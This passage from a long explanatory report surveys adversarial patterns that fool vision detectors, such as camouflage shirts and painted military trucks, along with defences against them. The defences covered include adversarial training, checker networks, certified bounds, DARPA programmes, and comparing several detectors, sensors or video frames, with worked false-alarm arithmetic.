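The patterns that artists and privacy activists make to confuse surveillance cameras are computed perturbations. *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, 2026) describes a demonstration by the artist Simon Weckert in which a camera's software drew a box labelled "person" around Koebler. The box disappeared when Koebler held up Weckert's patterned shirt and came back when the shirt was out of the way.

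A reporter saw this happen with a real shirt and a real camera, which is better evidence than exists for the trucks. But the camera was Weckert's own, and it ran a version of YOLO, the public family of detectors he had used to develop the pattern. Weckert made the shirt in response to new police cameras in Berlin, and he says he can't tell whether it works on them because the police won't disclose what software they use. This is the surrogate problem again, and Weckert has no access to the police system to check the result.

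In a more ambitious test in August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen and the motoring channel Donut Media covered a Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a commercial licence-plate camera. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). He also said that the system behind the pattern had produced designs that defeated all 11 open-source detectors he tested.

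The video came out some weeks later and showed a weaker result. As Carscoops (2026) describes it, the camera still detected the car even when the pattern covered its whole body, and at some moments the pattern seemed to make no difference. The camera failed to trigger only after the team covered the windows as well, which blocked the driver's view. By then the car was also extremely conspicuous to people.

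The final result is a success against a commercial camera, so such attacks are not confined to software that the attacker can inspect. But the demonstration involved only one car and one camera, and the people who ran it wanted it to work. The published accounts don't mention a control with a plain or random covering over the same surfaces, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the computed pattern and how much from hiding the windows.

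In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) worries that people will rely on adversarial clothing without good reason. He suspects that most of it is "security theater", because it has had little serious testing and a new version of the software may defeat it. Wearers also remain fully visible in the recording, so the clothing doesn't protect them from anyone who watches the footage.

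### How long does a pattern last?

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only for a short time. Ukraine would need to retrain its classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which Russia could change the paint and Ukraine would have to retrain again. Pictures of a second paint scheme appeared soon after the first.

The time a new scheme gains depends on how quickly each side can respond. Moore described an unfavourable case in which retraining takes six months and the enemy puts something else on its aircraft the next day. Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic for the defender, estimating that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and distributing a software update takes hours. If Russia repainted its trucks every 30 days and Ukraine needed 10 days to notice and respond, each scheme would work at most a third of the time. If Ukraine needed more than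 30 days, its detector would always be out of date.

In RAND's radar experiment, which took place entirely in simulation, retraining restored almost all of a detector's lost performance. The researchers added the bright echoes of small metal reflectors to radar images of military vehicles, which lowered the detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%. After they retrained it on images with reflectors, the score returned to 56%. The retraining covered a known trick in a known position, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would perform against a new trick.

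The defender first has to notice the problem. A missed vehicle produces no alert, and RAND says the time needed to discover an attack varies widely and depends partly on luck. Conspicuous paint makes the problem easier to notice, since photographs of the trucks soon spread online. Newdick adds that a drone could learn to look for the paint itself, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like it, and the disguise would then mark the truck as Russian.

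Retraining may endanger civilians, because Ukraine's drones attack trucks on roads that civilians also use. De Cubber warns that a detector trained to recognise military buses shouldn't extend the label to school buses. Similarly, teaching a detector to accept trucks in any colour or pattern may make it less able to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Training it on each new paint scheme separately avoids some of this danger, but a new scheme may then fool the detector until it is retrained.

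Computed patterns can stop working even if the defender doesn't know about them, because an ordinary software update can change the weaknesses they exploit. For this reason, Weckert plans to release a new shirt for each new version of YOLO. An army has less warning, since it may not know when the enemy has updated its software. It also has to retest its painted vehicles whenever it updates its own detector, because the pattern may hide them from the new version.

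## Can a detector recognise a perturbed input on its own?

Retraining a detector on a new paint scheme helps only after someone has noticed the scheme. Most research on defences aims to handle a perturbed input the first time it appears. The model may classify the input correctly despite the perturbation, or a companion program may flag the input as abnormal and reject it. Researchers usually call this program a detector too, but it is called a checker here to distinguish it from the automated detector it protects.

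A checker's detection rate is the share of perturbed inputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs it flags. Both are needed to judge a checker, since one that flagged every input would have a detection rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

### Training on perturbed images

In adversarial training, a program computes, for each photograph in a training batch, the perturbation within a fixed limit that makes the current model as wrong as possible. It then adjusts the model's weights so that the model labels the perturbed photographs correctly. The next batch gets new perturbations, computed against the new weights. Recomputing the perturbations takes a lot of computation, but without it the model would learn to resist only those that fooled an early version of it.

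*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected results for 186 models trained this way and published up to 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of ordinary photographs correctly, and 75.28% when AutoAttack could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Across 98 such models, the average was 87.5% on ordinary photographs and 53.4% under attack.

Adversarial training also makes models less accurate on unperturbed images. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the adversarially trained ones lost an average of 7.6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. An army using such a model would have this lower accuracy even when no one was attacking. The training also doesn't help the model flag the perturbations that still fool it.

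### A second network that refuses suspicious inputs

Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) based *SafetyNet* on the idea that a perturbed picture labelled "truck" produces different activity inside the network from a picture of a real truck. Their checker reduces each output of a late layer to a coarse code, such as on or off. It then compares the resulting pattern with stored patterns from natural and perturbed examples, and rejects the input if the pattern is more like the perturbed ones.

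The team used this to protect a classifier that judged whether a photograph and its depth map (a record of how far away each point is) showed a real scene. The checker wrongly rejected 9.4% of genuine pairs. With no attack, 9.7% of the fakes got past both the classifier and the checker. When attacks targeted both, the share rose to 16.3%.

Lu and colleagues also noticed that the hardest perturbations to catch were those that only just changed the label. For CIFAR-10, they added a rule that refuses an input if the second-highest probability is more than a quarter of the highest. The rule refused 44% to 63% of the perturbed photographs produced by attacks on both parts, and 7.2% of ordinary ones. Ordinary inputs can also exceed that ratio. In the earlier example, the rule would refuse both the perturbed left-turn sign, with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.41, and the unaltered sign, with 0.67 and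 0.24.

Many later checkers follow the same plan, which *FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) sets out as a general framework. The checker reads one or more layers, scores how well the activity matches stored examples of each class, combines the scores, and rejects the input if no class has enough support. This assumes that natural images occupy a small part of the space of all possible images and that perturbed ones fall outside it. Comparing every input with a large store of examples is slow, so *FADER* reduces the number of examples by a factor of up to 73 for handwritten digits and 50 for CIFAR-10, without losing accuracy.

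The newest checkers are close to perfect against standard attacks. *VoteAlign* (2026) reports detection rates of 99.48% to 100% for five attack configurations on ImageNet photographs, with 27 false alarms in 100,000 ordinary photographs. *NeuroTrace* (2026), which records how activity spreads through the network, was generally over 96% accurate when trained only on white-box attacks and tested only on black-box ones, or the reverse.

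A low false-alarm rate is very important when attacks are rare. Suppose a drone's software examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 10 carry an adversarial pattern. At VoteAlign's rates, the operator gets about 3 false alarms and 10 real ones. If the false-alarm rate were 5%, there would be about 500 false alarms and at most 10 real ones, and the operator would probably start ignoring all of them.

However, VoteAlign and the seven checkers it was compared with were all tested on the same perturbed photographs, so the comparison doesn't show how well VoteAlign would detect perturbations designed to evade it.

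### Comparing answers before and after a mild change

Some perturbations depend on exact pixel values. A checker can look for these by running the model on the input and on a copy with fewer colours or a slight blur, then comparing the two sets of probabilities.

Suppose the ordinary sign's probabilities move from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10, a total change of 0.04. The perturbed sign's probabilities move from 0.41, 0.49 and 0.10 to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, a total change of 0.38, and its label returns to "left". A threshold of 0.2 would separate the two signs.

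The best-known version is feature squeezing, from 2018. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) converted feature squeezing's published ImageNet results into a single figure that also counts false alarms. On at least 67% of photographs, the protected classifier was right about the original and either classified the perturbed version correctly or rejected it. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) compares methods including one abbreviated FS, apparently feature squeezing, which detected 56.7% to 93.2% of perturbed inputs across four attacks. These rates do not account for false alarms.

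This kind of checker works better against some selective attacks than others. It has a good chance of detecting the fragile perturbations that Crawford and colleagues made to get different outputs from near-identical networks. A pattern that works on a real truck from many distances and in different light is harder to detect, because it will probably still work after a slight blur.

### Attackers who know about the defence

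In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defence. A single input must then fool the classifier and be accepted by the checker as ordinary. This is the same kind of problem as selective evasion, with the checker in place of the spared model. Selective evasion worked well even between similar networks, so there was little reason to expect a checker to be safe.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods of detecting adversarial examples from seven papers and defeated all of them. Six were much less effective than their inventors had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was in use. Against attacks tailored to each method, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

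Tests of two checkers trained on perturbed examples show how much the attacker's knowledge matters. On handwritten digits, the checkers caught about 98% of the perturbed images when the attacker didn't know a checker was in use. Attacks tailored to the checkers succeeded every time, with changes only 10% to 13% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected network. On CIFAR-10, the checkers did poorly even against the unaware attacker, since catching 70% of the perturbed photographs meant also flagging 40% of the ordinary ones.

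Carlini and colleagues later argued that tests against non-adaptive attacks are "of very limited utility" and that developers should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. They allow a defence to depend on a small secret, but only if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker can't infer it from the system's outputs. The weights of a drone's onboard checker are a poor secret by this standard, because the enemy may capture the drone.

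Partial knowledge of a system can be enough to defeat its defences, so strict tests are still relevant to a battlefield, where an attacker often knows very little. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested nine defences against attackers who had no access to the weights but could query the system and had some or all of its training data. Seven of the nine improved security by less than 25% over an undefended network. A checker that fails these tests might still catch the patterns of a weaker attacker who can't query the system at all.

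In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) give the clearest recent figures for an adaptive test. Their checker is a second classifier that starts as a copy of the first. They trained it on photographs perturbed to fool both networks, so that it learned to recover the true label. When the system is in use, the first network picks a label and the second assigns that label a probability. If the probability is unusually low for that class, the system rejects the input. They set the cut-off for each class so that the system would reject about 5% of ordinary photographs. The table gives the detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate for attacks aimed at both networks.

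| Photographs | Each colour value changed by up to 8 steps | Straight-line distance of up to 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.8% | 2.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 41.7% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 (objects, larger images) | 46.9% | 62.0% |

The figures of 2.7% and 2.4% mean that the checker flagged perturbed photographs less often than ordinary ones. Vashagh and Razavi-Far present this as a weakness against a type of perturbation absent from training, but the size of the perturbations may explain much of it. Changing all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph by 8 steps gives a straight-line distance of only 1.74, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. A limit of 3.0 therefore allows much larger changes than the checker had trained on. The checker did well on the STL-10 photographs. If these had their usual size of 96 by 96 pixels, the same calculation gives 5.2, so the limit of 3.0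 was stricter than the one used in training.

A selective attacker must get past the enemy's checker as well as meet the usual two conditions, so even a mediocre checker may make selective evasion harder. None of these studies measured how much harder.

### Is detection any easier than classification?

Tramèr proved that, under certain assumptions, noticing that a picture has been altered is not much easier than identifying what it originally showed. If a checker and classifier together can handle every perturbation up to size ε, it is possible to build a classifier that correctly labels inputs with perturbations up to ε/2, without refusing any.

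The proof starts with a system that is reliable up to 8 steps for a photograph of a truck, meaning that it labels the original "truck" and either labels any version within 8 steps "truck" or refuses it. Suppose someone submits a version 4 steps from the original.

1. Run the system. If it gives a label, the label is "truck", because 4 steps is within its limit.
2. If it refuses, search all the images within 4 steps of the submitted one for an image that the system accepts. At least one exists, because the original is 4 steps away.
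3. Output the label of the accepted image. That image is at most 4 + 4 = 8 steps from the original, so the system must have labelled it "truck".

Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Step 3 adds two distances, so it only works for distance measures on which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Step 2 is a bigger problem, because searching every image within 4 steps would take an impossible amount of computing. Nobody can therefore use this classifier in practice, and the theorem doesn't rule out that detection is easy and practical classification much harder. Based on the state of research, Tramèr doubts this, because the evidence suggests that robust classifiers lack training data rather than computing power, and the construction needs no extra data.

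The result is most useful for testing whether a claim is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published checkers and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any that existed. One checker was reported to handle 75% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly when they were perturbed by a straight-line distance of up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at distances up to 1.45, where the best existing one managed 30%. Tramèr mainly attributes the implausible claims to most of the 14 having been tested only against fixed attacks.

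The same test can be applied to the 2026 results. VoteAlign caught over 99% of the perturbed photographs, including those with changes of up to 3 steps. If it could catch that share of all possible perturbations of that size, someone could in principle build an ImageNet classifier that lost almost no accuracy to changes of 1.5 steps. In Tramèr's comparison, the best ImageNet classifier was right only 55% of the time with changes of 1 step. It is much more likely that VoteAlign is very good at recognising standard attacks and that an attack tailored to it would evade it more often.

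Vashagh and Razavi-Far's result is easier to believe. On CIFAR-10, their system refused 5.6% of ordinary photographs and missed 57.2% of perturbed ones, and the classifier alone misclassified 7.0% of ordinary photographs. By Tramèr's method of adding up these errors, the system handled at least 30% of photographs correctly. The average adversarially trained classifier in Bunzel's collection was right 53% of the time at the same limit without refusing anything. On this measure, adversarial training worked better than adding a checker. But the 30% is a cautious lower bound, and the checker leaves the original classifier in place and warns the operator.

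### Guarantees up to a stated size

The evidence that adversarial training and ordinary checkers work comes only from attacks that people have tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated size to a particular input can alter the model's answer. For a certified checker, the proof shows that no such change can produce a wrong answer that the checker accepts.

One way to get such a proof is to calculate how fast a model's scores can change as the input changes. Suppose "truck" leads the next label by 2, and the lead can't shrink by more than 4 for each unit of change to the input. Then no change smaller than 0.5 units can overturn the answer. A change of 0.6 units might fool the model or might be harmless, and this calculation can't determine which. Any guarantee must be limited to changes of a stated size, because a large enough change alters the true label.

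A longer guaranteed distance means more refusals. To guarantee a distance of 0.5, a checker has to refuse every input with a lead of less than 2, and to guarantee 1.0, every input with a lead of less than 4. Many ordinary photographs have leads smaller than that. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), which uses this kind of calculation, reports detection rates of almost 100% for perturbations within its limit, but missed detections for larger ones. It also reports that the false-alarm rate rose quickly as the limit increased for a checker based on randomised smoothing, which runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and combines the answers.

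The loss of accuracy can be severe. Tramèr cites a certified CIFAR-10 classifier from 2020 that was provably correct on 39% of photographs for changes of up to 4 steps. An adversarially trained classifier from about the same time was correct on about 79% at that limit, but only against known attacks. If a checker refused every input for which the certified classifier's answer could not be proven correct, the system would also answer only about 39% of ordinary photographs correctly and would refuse most of the rest. A certified checker from 2021 handled 37% of photographs correctly at 8 steps, close to what Tramèr's theorem predicts from the certified classifier's 39% at 4 steps.

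Certificates of this kind are barely relevant to a painted truck, because they cover faint changes spread over the whole image, while paint can change some pixels by any amount.

### Finding and covering patches

An adversarial patch is conspicuous but confined to one area, so another possible defence is a program that looks for an area with unusual properties, covers it with a plain colour and runs the object detector on the result. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions. SAC uses a network trained to outline patches. Jedi looks for areas with high entropy, meaning a lot of irregular detail. PAD, which outperformed both, looks for areas that share little information with their surroundings and respond unusually to compression.

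Each method has weaknesses. Attackers can develop new patches against a network like SAC's, Jedi needs a well-chosen threshold, and PAD's optional refinement relies on a general-purpose segmentation model that may never have seen a patch. Covering a suspicious area also hides whatever the patch was on. This does little harm if the patch takes up part of a car's roof, but if bold paint covers a whole truck, the program would hide the truck. It would then be better to show the area to a person. IQT's finding that patches in overhead images are easy to find suggests this could work.

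Wang, Lau and colleagues preferred to make the detector less sensitive to patches. They studied a fixed camera looking down on a street, where the attacker puts a printed patch on the roof of a car. They had fewer than 1,000 labelled training images, too few for most defences. Their method blacks out everything except the cars in the training images and puts random patches on the cars, so that the detector learns to recognise a car even when it is partly covered. A detector trained only on these images could learn that anything that isn't black is a car, which would cause many false alarms, so the last stage of training adds back the original images.

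The detector's confidence stayed above 0.90 on images without patches. Under attack, it was up to 0.32 higher than with the best earlier defences. The digital tests included attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence, and tests with printed patches confirmed the improvement. Higher confidence doesn't always lead to more detections, though. If the detection threshold is 0.5, a 0.32 increase is enough to detect a car that previously scored 0.30, but not one that scored 0.10.

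The theory also largely excludes patches. A patch is usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels it covers, and this measure doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), which Tramèr's proof requires. Certified defences for object detectors are rare. Wang, Lau and colleagues note that one of them, ObjectSeeker, fails against multiple or large patches, and that randomised smoothing would have to run the detector thousands of times per frame.

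### What the US military has tried

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019. Most defences at the time worked only against particular attacks. According to DARPA's *GARD* page, the programme aimed to find defences against broad categories of attack, develop a theory of why models are vulnerable, and test defences in realistic scenarios.

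GARD's public output is mostly tools for testing. DARPA (2021) released Armory, a platform for running repeatable tests of defences, and APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical patches. GARD researchers also extended the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences. The release included a set of defences that Google researchers knew to be broken, so that others could practise finding the faults. This was probably as useful as another defence, since Carlini and Wagner had defeated all ten of the detection methods they tested.

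In March 2024, Matt Turek of DARPA said that the GARD programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks, and that the Pentagon's AI office had received some of them. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports his statements but gives no detection rates. The programme was winding down at the time, with no money requested for 2025.

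Its successor in this area, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests systems instead of building defences. It funds a "red team" to play the enemy and attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could field within one to three years. DARPA's *SABER* page says that adversarial attacks have mostly taken place in well-controlled conditions, that nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings, and that the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". This uncertainty remains after five years of GARD, and it applies to the attacks as much as to the defences.

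DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme. It starts with four months of planning and nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, then repeats the exercises with drones, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. Nathaniel Bastian, who runs the programme, told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had focused too much on the model, when an enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors or the data links.

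The public documents on SABER contain plans and contracts but no test results. BAE Systems received $3.9 million in February 2026 to develop physical, cyber and electronic attacks, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests, so some of the work may continue into 2028.

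## Can comparing several detectors expose selective evasion?

A selective attack makes two models disagree, which can expose it. If the defender also runs a model that the attack doesn't affect, one model detects a truck and the other doesn't. The defender then knows that at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody has seen this kind of attack before.

Comparing detectors works only if the defender has a model that the input doesn't fool. In the military scenario, that model belongs to the attacker, and the defender has no copy of it. An army with one detector has nothing to compare, and an army with several gets no warning if the perturbation fools them all in the same way. But a defender may not need the attacker's model. In Mamede and colleagues' tests, a perturbation computed on one deepfake detector usually left another unaffected, so almost any sufficiently different model might work.

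A defender is best placed to expose selective evasion when it owns both models. Hao and colleagues' DIVA attack fooled a compressed network but not the original. A company that runs the compressed network on a device and the original on its server could therefore notice the attack by sending some of the device's images to the server and comparing the two models' answers.

### Several transcripts of the same recording

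Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018) tested this idea on speech recognition in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*. They borrowed it from multiversion programming, a practice dating from 1977 in which several teams independently write a program to the same specification, so that the programs are unlikely to share a flaw.

The target was an early version of DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recogniser. The team compared its transcripts with those of a later DeepSpeech version and of commercial services from Google and Amazon. In one example, a perturbed recording of "I wish you wouldn't" caused the target to output "a sight for sore eyes". Google's and Amazon's services transcribed the recording correctly, and the later DeepSpeech version output "I wish you live".

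Their checker converts each transcript into a code for its pronunciation, so that different spellings of similar sounds match. It then scores how similar each transcript is to the target's, and a small classifier uses the scores to label the recording as ordinary or perturbed. The table gives the results for 2,400 ordinary and 2,400 perturbed recordings.

| Compared with the target | False alarms | Missed attacks |
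|---|---|---|
| Google's service | 1.71% | 0.46% |
| Later DeepSpeech version | 0.38% | 0.50% |
| Amazon's service | 0.25% | 0.34% |
| All three | 0.04% | 0.21% |

The 0.04% is one false alarm in 2,400 recordings, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.23%. The comparison also needs an accurate second recogniser. When the team used Kaldi, which made many mistakes on ordinary recordings, the checker's accuracy fell below 80%.

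All of these attacks targeted one recogniser. Zeng and colleagues knew of no systematic way to fool several at once, so they simulated such attacks by giving the checker high similarity scores for the recognisers the attack supposedly fooled. A checker trained only on the real attacks caught 99.8% of simulated attacks that fooled the target and one other recogniser, but only 30% to 65% of those that fooled the target and two others. Training on simulated attacks that fooled three of the four recognisers raised the detection rate to about 98%, but also raised the false alarm rate to 3.47%. No version of the checker could catch an attack that made all four produce the same wrong transcript.

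### Two networks, one image

*Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch* (Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2018) compared two image networks of different designs, each about 92% accurate on CIFAR-10. A small classifier received both networks' probabilities and caught 91% to 97% of the photographs perturbed by four kinds of attack. About half the test images were perturbed, and the classifier's overall accuracy was 91% to 93%, which implies false alarms on roughly 7% to 11% of ordinary photographs. When trained on any one of the four attacks, it was 89% to 93% accurate on the others. But each attack targeted only one of the two networks.

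Results can be much worse when the perturbation comes from a third network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018) tested an ensemble (a group of models used together) against such images. The ensemble caught 43.88% of perturbed images while rejecting 11.69% of ordinary ones. When the researchers limited false rejections to 3%, it caught only 15.41% of perturbed images. Some of the missed images may not have fooled any network in the ensemble, so missing them would have done no harm. Still, an army would be in a similar position if the enemy computed its pattern on a surrogate network.

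Object detectors offer more to compare, because two models can disagree about where an object is as well as what it is. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compared a detector with a segmentation model, which outlines each object. If the detector finds a objects, the segmentation model finds b, and m of them match in both position and label, their consistency score works out as

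C = 2m / (a + b).

For one pair of models, the average score was 0.91 on ordinary driving images, 0.10 when an attack targeted the detector, and 0.06 when one targeted the segmentation model. With the best pairs, a randomly chosen perturbed image scored lower than a randomly chosen ordinary one 99.9% of the time. The team also drove a car towards a printed stop sign designed to fool the detector. The detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still found it, and the system logged an alert.

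However, a score for the whole image may not reveal a smaller attack. If an attacker hides one of ten vehicles in a scene from the detector only, the score is 18/19, or about 0.95, which is higher than the average for ordinary images. To find one hidden truck, a defender has to compare the models object by object, and every extra comparison is another chance of a false alarm.

### How many of the alarms are real?

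Ordinary mistakes also make models disagree. Take two yes-or-no detectors that are each right 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on

2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%

of ordinary inputs. If 1 input in 1,000 is an attack and attacks always cause disagreement, then 1,000 inputs produce 1 real alarm and about 95 false ones. Only about 1 alarm in 96 is real, even though the comparison catches every attack.

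Real models rarely make independent mistakes, because the same blurred or half-hidden vehicles are hard for all of them. If q is the share of ordinary inputs that both detectors get wrong, they disagree on 2 × (5% − q) of those inputs. *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception* (2020) uses a statistic called kappa to measure how differently models behave. When kappa is calculated from whether each detector is right or wrong, it is 0 if their mistakes coincide only as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they always coincide.

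| Both wrong | Kappa | Disagreement on ordinary inputs | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (independent) | 0 | 9.5% | 1 in 96 |
| 2.5% | 0.47 | 5% | 1 in 51 |
| 4% | 0.79 | 2% | 1 in 21 |
| 4.9% | 0.98 | 0.2% | 1 in 3 |

The last column assumes that the attack always spares one of the detectors. In that case, shared mistakes help the defender by reducing false alarms. This is why a compressed model and its original could make a good pair against an attack like DIVA.

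But detectors that make the same ordinary mistakes probably share weaknesses to attacks too. When two yes-or-no detectors are both wrong, they agree, so the defender gets no warning. If both are wrong on the same 4% of ordinary inputs and 80% of attacks fool both, the comparison misses four attacks in five, and only about 1 alarm in 101 is real.

The same calculation makes the published results look weaker. If 1 input in 1,000 is an attack, about 7 in 10 alarms from Zeng and colleagues' best checker would be real, or 3 in 10 if its true false-alarm rate were 0.23%. About 1 in 36 alarms would be real for the version that anticipates attacks on three recognisers. For Monteiro and colleagues' pair of image networks, it would be about 1 in 76, assuming a 93% detection rate and a 7% false-alarm rate.

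### Making models fail differently

The defender wants models that agree on ordinary inputs and disagree on perturbed ones. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) trains for this directly, by minimising

J = J_e + λ J_a.

J_e measures the models' errors on ordinary images, J_a measures how much they agree on randomly perturbed ones, and λ sets the weight given to agreement. Agreement between two models is calculated by multiplying their probabilities for each label and adding up the results. Two models that both output 0.9 and 0.1 have an agreement of 0.82. If one of them switches to 0.1 and 0.9, their agreement falls to 0.18.

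Detectors that disagree on random perturbations may still agree on computed ones. According to figures that Monteiro and colleagues collected, this method caught 99.8% of CIFAR-10 perturbations from a simple one-step attack, but only 48.8% from a version that repeats the step and 42.6% from an attack that looks for very small changes.

Diversity can also help an ensemble give the right answer. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) trained five networks to differ, which raised their combined accuracy under a standard repeated-step attack from 37.4% to 44.2%, with no loss on ordinary photographs. Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defences against black-box attackers, including this one and two others that use several models. Seven of the nine brought only marginal improvements, so at least one of these three did too.

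*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses randomness to generate ten different versions of an object detector for every camera frame. Each version adjusts the weights randomly and shuffles the pixels within small blocks of the image in its own way. The versions are trained to work with shuffled images. With neither kind of variation, a computed patch hid stop signs in 70.5% of test images. Varying the weights alone reduced this to 61.3%, shuffling alone to 49.8%, and both together to 19.5%.

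At first, the system accepted any object that any version found, which produced many false detections. A patch tends to suppress a real object in some versions but not others, while the versions agree more about ordinary false detections. Wu and colleagues therefore changed the system to keep the weak detections that the versions disagree about most. This restored most of the lost accuracy on ordinary images without making the patch more effective.

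In *Divided We Fall* (December 2025), Meymani and Razavi-Far use a mixture of experts, a group of networks whose answers another network weights and combines. They first trained one expert on ordinary photographs, four on one-step perturbations and four on repeated-step perturbations, then trained the whole mixture together. On CIFAR-10, the mixture was 91% accurate on ordinary photographs and about 64% accurate under repeated-step attacks with full access to the system. A single adversarially trained network scored 88% and 58%. Training the mixture took about 240 GPU-hours.

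The 64% is probably too high, because the same attacks left unprotected networks with 37% to 47% accuracy, while attacks of this strength with full access usually fool such networks almost every time. The mixture also blends its experts' answers without raising an alarm when they differ, so the experiment doesn't show whether their disagreement would reveal an attack. It might not, because all nine experts have the same design and eight started with adversarial training, which tends to give models similar weaknesses.

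Chen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about diversity, since their best pairs were models of similar design. An attack on one model usually disrupted the other too, but the two then detected different numbers, sizes and types of nonexistent objects. This result probably depends on the attack, which aimed to cause as many errors as possible. If a pattern removed just one truck from both models' outputs, the outputs would still match, and a pair of similar models would be a poor choice.

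### A second sensor

A pattern that affects only visible light doesn't fool a thermal camera, so comparing detections from thermal and ordinary cameras can reveal the evasion. This requires a separate detector for each sensor. Merging the images before detection may remove the protection, since one of Zhu and colleagues' outfits fooled a merged system much more often than it fooled pairs of separate detectors.

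Even then, an attacker can target both sensors. Wei and colleagues' patches hid pedestrians from both detectors in 73.3% of simulated image pairs, so comparing those detectors could have exposed at most 26.7% of the attacks.

Different sensors also disagree more often for reasons unrelated to evasion. An ordinary camera may clearly show a truck that has stood in the cold all night, while a thermal camera barely shows it. The reverse is true of a warm truck in the dark. In some cases, no second sensor can check the first. Chen and colleagues point out that only a camera can read traffic signs or detect the colour of a traffic light. Radar might confirm that there is a sign by the road, but not whether its arrow points left or right.

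### The same object a moment later

A defender with one camera and one detector can still compare successive frames. Trucks and road signs don't vanish, so if a detector finds one and then loses it without an obvious reason, something may be wrong. This check works only if the adversarial pattern fails in at least one frame, but it doesn't require a second detector that the pattern doesn't affect.

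Wu and colleagues built a version of their system that uses a tracker to predict where each object should appear next. An object that drives away shrinks before it disappears, so the tracker flags objects that vanish suddenly. If one stays missing for three frames, the system switches on the ten detector versions to look for it. Running all ten continuously cut the speed on a vehicle-grade computer from 66.9 frames per second to 5.4. When they ran only after a sudden disappearance, the system kept about its normal speed until an attack began and averaged 13.9 frames per second during one.

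They tested it outdoors with a printed patch on a stop sign. The patch had no effect on the unprotected detector beyond 12 metres, but hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in all frames between 8 and 4. Over the whole approach, the patch hid the sign in 5.8% of frames with tracker-controlled protection and in 2.5% with all ten versions always running. The protection was weaker in a separate test on a car travelling at 20 km/h. Two patches that hid the sign from the unprotected detector 76% and 72% of the time still hid it about 34% of the time from the tracker version.

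The check fails if the pattern works from the first frame, because there is no earlier detection to compare against. The printed patches in RAND's trial worked only at low altitude, so a drone descending toward the Jeep would detect it and then lose it. A drone that took off nearby might never detect it.

Requiring two detectors to disagree on several frames in a row can also reduce false alarms. If they disagree on 9.5% of ordinary frames and each frame is independent, they disagree on three in a row only 0.09% of the time. In practice, frames aren't independent, and an ordinary mistake can easily last for three of them.

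### Asking a person

Comparing models gives the operator a reason to look at a truck that one model missed and another found. The operator can often settle the disagreement, because people can still recognise the object after most perturbations.

The time needed to check alarms depends on the false-alarm rate. If a drone's software examines 10,000 vehicles and 1 in 1,000 carries an adversarial pattern, the two independent detectors in the earlier example produce about 959 alarms, 10 of them real. At 10 seconds each, checking them takes about 2 hours and 40 minutes. If the detectors disagree on only 2% of the vehicles without a pattern, there are about 210 alarms, and checking them takes 35 minutes.

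People are not a perfect reference either. Elsayed and colleagues found that perturbations could mislead people who saw an image very briefly, so an operator who glances at each alarm is more vulnerable than one who studies it. Wu and colleagues note that attacks using fake objects, such as phantom road signs, may deceive people as well as machines.

### Aiming at every model

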